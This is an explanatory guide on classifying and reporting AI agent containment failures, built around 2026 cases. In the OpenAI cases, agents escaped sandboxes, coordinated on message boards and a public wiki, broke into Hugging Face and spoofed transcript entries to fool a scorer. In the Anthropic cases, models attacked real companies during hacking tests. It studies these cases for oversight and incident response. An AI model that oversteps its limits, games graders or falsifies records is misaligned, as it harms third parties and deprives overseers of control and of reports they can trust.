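# Mandatory Reporting of AI Agent Containment Failures: How to Classify, Report and Publish Them

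## What a containment failure is and what a report is for

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and software that let it act by itself toward a goal, for example by running programs, browsing websites, sending messages or filling in forms. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and limits, and is often the company that built the model. A containment failure is any event in which the agent acts beyond the limits the operator set, or beyond limits the operator mistakenly believed were in place.

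In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies acknowledged that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Laws in the European Union and three US states require AI developers to report some events like these. People still disagree about which events the laws should cover, and as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

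### Sandboxes and reduced safeguards

A developer that wants to know what an agent can do has to let it act, preferably in a sandbox, which is a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation, and restrict which code it can run and what it can reach. OpenAI turns off internet access for some tasks, and in most tests each agent is supposed to work without contact with the others. But the isolation is seldom total. At the time of the events described below, for example, OpenAI let its agents install software packages through a service it hosted internally.

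Developers sometimes remove safeguards on purpose when they test a model in a sandbox. Publicly released models come with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity such as attacks on computer systems. If a developer left them on while testing how well a model can carry out such attacks, it would mostly be testing the filters. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement on the Hugging Face case that it ran the test without these classifiers to estimate the models' maximum capability. Removing them makes the measurement more accurate but leaves the sandbox as almost the only safeguard.

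### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to August 2026

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and to decide which safeguards a released model needs. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution.

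The trouble began about two months before anyone outside OpenAI noticed it. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that should have been working alone left a note for other agents on an internal system. On May 26 an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both behaviours in late May. On July 4 heavy agent activity knocked out the internal system. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, closed some of the gaps and then rebuilt the system. Testing then resumed. OpenAI later wrote that the leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

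By July 8 agents working on ExploitGym had exploited previously unknown software flaws to get back on the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, though agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. On July 9 an agent took control of a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. On July 11 and 12 the agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find ExploitGym solutions. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents had already found the correct flag by cheating, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

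Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but it could not tell whose system it was. It wrongly guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safety rules bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

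On the day of that notice, the agents were still active, now inside OpenAI's own networks, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 led to an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI's staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly acknowledged its part on July 21.

OpenAI said that its first acknowledgement was provisional. It described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI added that it had never intended to release the model, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The late-May sightings became public only in the fuller account of August 26, which appeared the same day as an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

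OpenAI also found later that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT, which were missing from the tests. The tests also ran without the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate should be treated with some caution because it describes the system as it stood in August, after the company had studied the incident.

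### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Both companies described these events in computer security terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The phrase fits Hugging Face's position well, because an intruder got in. It fits OpenAI's position less well because, although OpenAI had lost control of some of its research systems, the larger problem was that its own agents were the intruders.

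In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a term for that side of the event. Their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), defines a control incident (in full, an "SI control incident") as any occurrence in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that its operator put in place to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", which Johnson calls the government's now-preferred term, and the agencies use it where others write AI. They define an SI agent as a system that takes in information and autonomously acts on its environment toward a specified goal. That definition would fit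 an ordinary AI agent, so the term does not imply a separate class of machine.

An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, which is called prompt injection, the agencies regard the agent as instructed and do not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. It would still be a containment failure, which is the broader term and covers any cause. A control incident can happen during development, testing or everyday use, and it does not require an outside victim. By that wording, the unauthorised internet access of May 26 was arguably already a control incident, six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is uncertain because the definition does not say what counts as "significant".

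The formal definition is the one to use, although NSA (2026), a press release for the guidance, describes control incidents slightly differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The formal definition depends on the operator's controls, not the user's intent. An agent that defeats a control without affecting anything outside the lab might also meet the formal definition without fitting the press release's description.

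The same guidance defines a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, an engineer might find a working internet connection on a test machine that should have none, before any agent has used it.

The agencies distinguish their new term, "control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers a violation, or an imminent threat of one, of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

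A containment failure can occur without a cybersecurity incident, and a cybersecurity incident can occur without a containment failure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a containment failure of this kind. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The model had crossed a boundary without breaking into anything. In contrast, a thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies customer records causes a cybersecurity incident that involves no AI agent. The Hugging Face break-in was both a containment failure and a cybersecurity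 incident, with its source at OpenAI and targets at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The line is less clear than the source-and-target formula suggests. The federal definition includes breaches of acceptable-use policy, so a lawyer could probably argue that it covers the visa applications too. Human error makes the line even less clear, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration.

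### Four purposes of a report

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework Global Edition* (2023) advises governments to decide what a reporting rule is for before writing it, because different purposes require different levels of detail. The US did not do this for cybersecurity. Of 22 federal agencies with cyber reporting requirements, only three recognise or accept another agency's form, according to government figures that Healey cites in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026). Healey argues that attempts to harmonise these rules will fail until governments know which decisions the reports should drive, because those decisions determine when reports are due and what they must contain. For containment failures, four purposes matter.

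The most urgent use of a report is to help defenders while an attack is under way, when they need whatever the operator knows, however rough. Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing which model was attacking it. The commercial AI services it first tried for analysing the attack logs blocked its requests because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A call from OpenAI that week would have identified the model and might have helped with the blocked requests; OpenAI did later admit Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cyber defence. But a duty to report could not have prompted that call before July 20, when OpenAI worked out whose agents they were.

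The next purpose of a report is to warn the people affected. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) explains that many US states require companies to tell consumers when their data is breached, so that they can guard against identity theft. A good warning is short and practical, and doesn't need to explain why an agent behaved as it did. Hugging Face recommended that its users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. OpenAI contacted the owners of other services its agents had used, and reported the flaws in the software to its maker.

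A supervisor needs evidence to judge how a company handled a containment failure. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) base the case for mandatory reporting on the gap between what AI companies know about their technology and what governments know. They wanted OpenAI to answer the questions a supervisor would ask: how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it told those affected. These answers take weeks to establish and can embarrass the company. OpenAI's statement of July 21 did not mention that a team had seen warning signs in May.

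The last purpose is learning across the industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses of incident information beyond the individual case, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, evaluating safeguards and pricing insurance. Near misses matter most here because, as Hoefer observes, they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. Learning requires many comparable reports, but the company's name is often unnecessary. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports.

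These purposes conflict. An emergency message has to go out before anyone understands the event, so it is poor evidence for a supervisor. A candid report is useful to other developers, but also to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to establish what the company knew and when. Hoefer expects this second conflict to grow as reports improve.

### Authority, victim, public

The word "report" can also mean a confidential report to an authority, a notice to a victim or a public disclosure. NIST, NSA and CISA list these as separate practices. The confusion predates AI agents. In testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Miller (2021) urged lawmakers to keep security incident reporting separate from data breach notification and threat information sharing. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), draw a similar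 distinction for AI, treating incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body and information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

Hugging Face's July 16 notice covers all three. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, it promised to contact any affected parties directly, and the notice itself was public. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and published a statement, but it was unclear whether the state laws that Arnold and Llerena examined required OpenAI to report to any authority.

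No single channel serves all four purposes. A public post can warn people whom the operator cannot identify, but attackers will read it too. A confidential report can include details a company would never publish, but other developers learn nothing from it unless the authority passes the lessons on. Arnold and Llerena worry about this because a report that stays inside a state agency with little power to act takes nearly as much work to produce as one that reaches the people who could use it.

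## Reconstructing what happened and whose agent it was

To classify a containment failure, people need to know what the operator told the agent to do, which limits were in place, what the agent did and when people noticed. Most of this information is on the operator's machines, and some of it may disappear within weeks unless somebody saves it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as nascent in AI safety and warns that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

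### Causes and the evidence for them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework for working out why an agent caused an incident. They adapted it from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from a company's practices down to one person's mistake. They look for three kinds of cause:

- System factors are choices in building the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
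- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: how the task was worded, which tools the agent had and what information it came across.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in what the agent did. It may have missed something, misjudged what it meant, chosen badly or carried out a reasonable choice badly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

The categories can overlap. For example, a reward signal used in training is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever category points to a useful fix.

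They also show how much an investigator can learn without the operator's records. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had missed the hidden commands, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the commands as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Those two faults require different repairs, and an investigator would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to tell which had occurred.

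### What to preserve

Ezell and colleagues match each record to the kinds of cause it can reveal. Many records help reveal only one kind. For example, a developer's change log can expose a system factor, and a user's prompt can expose a contextual one. The model's actions and written reasoning can help reveal all three kinds, so they are probably the worst records to lose. For a reporting decision, the operator also needs a record of what its own staff knew and did.

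| Record | What it can later establish |
|---|---|
| Instructions and task text | What the operator asked for and prohibited, and so whether an action was uninstructed |
| Environment settings | Which limits really existed, as opposed to those the operator believed in |
| Action logs | What the agent did, in what order, and which outside systems it touched |
| The model's written reasoning | What the agent was trying to achieve, and whether it recognised a limit before crossing it |
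| Model version | Which model acted, where else it is running, and whether investigators can rerun the event |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether a safeguard failed or the operator had removed it |
| Monitor alerts | When the operator could first have known |
| Human decisions | Who knew what, when they knew it, and what they did next |

The instructions an agent was given can change how its actions are judged. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only one specified software flaw, so an agent that tried another route was breaking a written rule. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different hacking test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the institute's agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it. The institute considers this a potential contributing cause of two unsanctioned actions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend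 that operators give agents clear instructions about a task's scope and restrictions. Such instructions help control the agent and also serve as evidence if it ignores them.

An agent's written reasoning is valuable, but investigators need to check it against the action logs. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's explicit reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

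Ezell and colleagues would have incident reports include the exact model version, basic facts about the agent's tools and a redacted activity log. The developer would keep the complete logs, system documentation and details of each interaction with a tool, and give them to investigators on request. Investigators can only get the logs if they still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that a developer extends when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

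Three of the ten practices in the US agencies' guidance concern this record. Operators should monitor for unexpected activity, validate and secure the monitors, and collect, retain and analyse evidence. Securing the monitors matters because an agent that can tamper with a monitor can also tamper with the evidence of what it did.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The best public example to follow is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems.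 They also could not run the research model behind roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI gave the investigators two main sources, a copy of the improvised message board the agents used to communicate and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way would tend to overstate how many agents took part. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

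METR then tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

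METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Many had concluded that their task was impossible, and they believed that the scorer would reject a correct flag if they had obtained it improperly. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

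These findings fit the framework of Ezell and colleagues well. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. This contextual factor pushed agents to look for other routes. The research model's unusual persistence was a system factor. Because the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, joining it was an error of decision-making.

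Classification is complicated because agents on the board received assignments from other agents, and METR says they may have treated these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. The attack probably still counts as uninstructed under the US agencies' definition, because the other agents were neither the operator nor an adversary.

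The investigation's narrow scope left a lot unanswered. OpenAI set the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour, but none about how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated Hugging Face, or how well OpenAI had responded. As a result, METR could say almost nothing about who at OpenAI knew what and when, though it could say a lot about what the agents did.

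In July, METR had published a longer list of questions an investigation should answer. The Decoder reported that these included whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The August report is best read as a narrower investigation.

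### Missing records, altered records and self-investigation

Some of the evidence was lost before METR arrived. OpenAI's July 6 rebuild of its internal package service erased the messages that agents had left there. The rebuild was a sensible security measure, but METR saw only one transcript from before it. The single-use infrastructure that the US agencies recommend creates a similar risk, so an operator that discards each machine after a test has to store the logs elsewhere first.

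Most of the later transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. None included the time of each action, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents had altered other records. METR found "spoofed" entries in about 7% of the transcripts, which showed one command when the agent had run another. The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, and METR found no sign that they were trying to fool human investigators. All the spoofing it found consisted of small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. Agents could also have altered the message board, because by July 19 they had administrator access to the cluster that hosted it, and OpenAI did not make METR's copy until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially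 changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

An operator should therefore keep at least one log where the agent cannot write to it. Records held by other organisations are useful for the same reason. Hugging Face's logs, for example, could help confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of the attack.

There was also far too much data for three people to read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers had run on. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also thought the investigation would have been impossible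 in the available time without them.

A company investigating itself is also a problem, and an outside team only partly solves it if the company sets the team's terms. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to say whether it thought OpenAI had removed something important, and it reported no such removals beyond those marked in the text. It also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

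Critics wanted METR to be more independent of OpenAI. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that groups like METR depend on AI companies for continued access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. His criticism is fairer about the investigation's scope, but seems too strong about its findings, since METR published several that embarrassed OpenAI.

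An operator's own investigation is still necessary, because only the operator can search all of its records. OpenAI reported that its inquiry found other organisations whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used. Those organisations might never have found out otherwise. Outside investigators may get better access in future. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, according to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026).

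### Attribution from the outside

A victim doesn't have the operator's records, so it has to work out from its own records whether the intruder was an AI agent and, if so, whose. Hugging Face could tell that its intruder was an AI agent, but it didn't know whose until OpenAI came forward.

An agent can also have two organizations behind it, because one company may build the model and another organization may run it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, OpenAI built the model and the institute ran it. The agent used a credential that another AI company's agent had left exposed online, so anyone who traced the credential might have blamed the wrong company.

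In 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board to share test answers and ways around their restrictions. They posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective investigated whose agents they were and concluded that they were OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story in September.

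The researchers had several clues:

- About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, as Nolan reports. This is weak evidence, since an agent or a person can choose any name.
- About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other companies.
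- The researchers found related traffic from the service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages, as described in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Ordinary ChatGPT users can trigger that service too.
- Addresses on OpenAI's own network first visited the wiki on June 21, in a pattern that looked like a person browsing. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents stopped editing the next day.

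The last clue is the strongest, because few other explanations fit the timing. It also bears on what OpenAI knew, since the researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the activity and shut it down in June, more than two months before the company acknowledged it. In its public statement, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity, but it did say that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning cases where a model acts against human intentions, largely as a research question. A company that treats such an event as research may never open the incident log it needs to decide whether to report.

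Evidence also disappeared on the victim's side, because the wiki's moderator had deleted many of the agents' posts before the researchers arrived. A site owner in that position should save copies of the posts and the server logs before cleaning up.

Volunteers then looked for more sites by searching for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. By September 10 they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and although the volunteers could read what the agents had written, they could not link most of the new sites to any company. Fortune (2026) also reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded agents' queries, along with one user's access key.

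GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that lawmakers require more reliable agent attribution and specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The two proposals depend on each other. If a victim plants a unique string of text where an intruding agent will read it, an AI company could later find the responsible account by searching its logs for that string, but only if it still has the logs. Under a 30-day retention limit, records of the June wiki activity would have been gone by the time outsiders discovered it in late August. The method would also fail against an open-weight model run on a private machine, because no AI company would hold the logs.

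A victim also needs somewhere to send its evidence. The US agencies recommend that operators give outsiders a channel for reporting control incidents. If such channels had existed, the wiki's moderator could have sent a few of the posts to the likely companies in June and asked each to check its records.

### Time to detect and time to stop

Once the record is in order, an operator can measure how quickly it noticed the failure and how quickly it ended it. These need separate measurements, as an incident on September 20, 2026 shows. An OpenAI agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence:

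| Event | Time since the agent's first successful query |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system raises an alert | About 12 minutes |
| Employee acknowledges the alert | About 15 minutes |
| Staff end the training run by hand | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

The training run should have stopped automatically, but it did not, so most of the two and a half hours in the headline figure passed after detection. Better monitoring would have saved at most 12 minutes, whereas a working automatic stop could have saved more than two hours.

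Detection was the weaker part in July, when eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. That figure depends on when the count starts, since an OpenAI team had already seen warning signs in May. Minutes or weeks can pass between an alert, an employee acknowledging it and a manager understanding what happened, so the operator should record the time of each.

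## Misconfiguration or agent-initiated escape

Once an operator has a record of the event, it has to explain why the limit failed. People usually explain these incidents as either a misconfiguration (somebody set up the environment wrongly) or an agent-initiated escape (the agent got out by its own efforts). Both labels can apply to the same incident, although people often argue as if one excluded the other. "Misconfiguration" describes the state the barrier was in, while "agent-initiated escape" describes what the agent did about it.

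One event can therefore be both a misconfiguration and an agent-initiated escape. Suppose an engineer mistakenly leaves a test machine connected to the internet, and an agent whose instructions forbid outside contact finds the connection and uses it. The engineer's mistake doesn't explain why the agent used the connection despite its instructions. The US agencies' guidance includes an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error among its examples of control incidents. An operator that traces the failure to its own staff still has to account for what the agent did.

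### Five questions, in order

The test below begins with questions that configuration files and prompts can settle, and leaves the ones that need more interpretation until later.

1. Did a working barrier exist? A barrier works if an agent has to defeat it or find a way around it to get past. If there was no working barrier, the investigator should record whether it was missing by mistake or by design, since some operators deliberately give an agent open internet access and rely on written rules.
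2. Did the operator tell the agent about the limit? A rule ("do not contact outside systems") is better than a description ("this machine has no internet access"). An agent can follow a rule even if the connection turns out to be open. If a description turns out to be false, the agent has to work out what that means, and it may get this wrong.
3. Did the operator or an adversary instruct the action?
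4. Is there evidence that the agent recognised the limit? The evidence may be in its written reasoning or in its behaviour.
5. Did the agent then stop, continue, or try to conceal what it had done?

The third question is mainly meant to identify prompt injection. The agencies treat an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden commands as instructed, so the event is closer to an ordinary attack that uses the agent as a tool. An investigator can often answer the question by searching everything the agent read before the action for instructions to take that action.

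Some cases will be mixed. If an attacker uses hidden text to tell an agent to send a file to a stranger, and the agent breaks into a second system to get the file, the attacker directed the sending but perhaps not the break-in. An agent can also get an idea from text that gives it no orders. In one incident below, a document contained instructions for employees of a fictional company to install software that did not exist. The model responded by publishing malicious software under that name, though nobody had asked it to.

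The answers lead to five classes. Their names are shorthand and do not come from any law.

| Class | Barrier | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Directed action | Working or missing | Carried out an instruction from the operator or an adversary |
| Unwitting crossing | Missing | Crossed the limit when neither a rule nor clear evidence had revealed it |
| Halted crossing | Missing | Stopped once it recognised the limit |
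| Continued crossing | Missing | Carried on despite a rule or clear evidence |
| Defeated barrier | Working | Overcame the barrier or found a way around it |

A continued crossing can be both a misconfiguration and an agent-initiated escape. This happens when the barrier was missing by mistake and the agent decided to carry on. A defeated barrier is an agent-initiated escape even if human error made it easier to defeat. Concealment can occur in any class, so it needs its own entry in the record.

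### Anthropic's July review

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 led Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model got online and broke into a real organisation's systems.

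All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden flag. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the July review.

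The first two questions have the same answers in all three incidents. The barrier was missing by mistake, and the operator had given the model a description but no rule. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the flag.

It is harder to say whether the operator had instructed the attacks. They were probably "uninstructed" in the agencies' sense, though a company's lawyer could dispute this. Anthropic argued in July that the models were doing what they had been told, because a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack an external system. The models were told to attack a system, but the prompts described a fictional company on a closed network, and no reasonable reading of them authorised an attack on a real business.

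The three models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. It could not find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and it attacked anyway. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
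- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.
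- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It had treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. When it realised that this one belonged to an unconnected company, it stopped.

On these facts, the research model's run was a halted crossing and the four Opus 4.7 runs were continued crossings. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. If it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, its run looks like an unwitting crossing, which is roughly how Anthropic saw it in July. The company called the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test around a model. It added that the line between the two was not perfectly sharp, and that Mythos 5 had gone to greater lengths than it should have, whatever it believed.

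### The September reassessment

Six weeks later Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew part of its July view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them. It now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the misconfiguration. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

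Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which the researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its original run, sometimes after editing what it had just seen, and recorded what it did next. They also showed single pieces of evidence to copies of the model that had not been through the run.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the outputs the model had received probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the signs but rarely did so during the task. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding further signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11% without the added signs, but it still took actions outside the sandbox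 in roughly 45%, about as often as before.

Only telling the model outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This fits a continued crossing much better than an unwitting one, because the model had a great deal of evidence and, in the replays, its behaviour barely depended on whether it acknowledged that evidence.

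The research model also looks worse after the replays. In July, Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from the model's decision to stop and tentatively suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But when researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original run still counts as a halted crossing, because the class describes what happened in that run and not the model, which might well have carried on for much longer.

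Opus 4.7 was different again. It usually accepted that its target was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. What mattered was permission:

| What the researchers added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
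| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

These results support asking whether the operator stated a rule. The original prompts contained none, and one clear sentence would probably have prevented the attack with this model. But a rule can lose its effect over a long run. A reminder about scope made Mythos 5 stop immediately in 90% of replays when it came just before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

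Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's own software, kept the command for doing so from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. In its reasoning, the model treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and only about 1% of that reasoning raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unconnected.

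Of the four incidents, this one comes closest to a model crossing a boundary unknowingly, and human error contributed to it twice. Anthropic found it less worrying than the others, largely because the model had tried to quit. A working way to quit might also have prevented the research model's attack. When replays offered that model a penalty-free way to end its task, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down.

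To check for other cases, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. Anthropic found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

### Irregular's explanation

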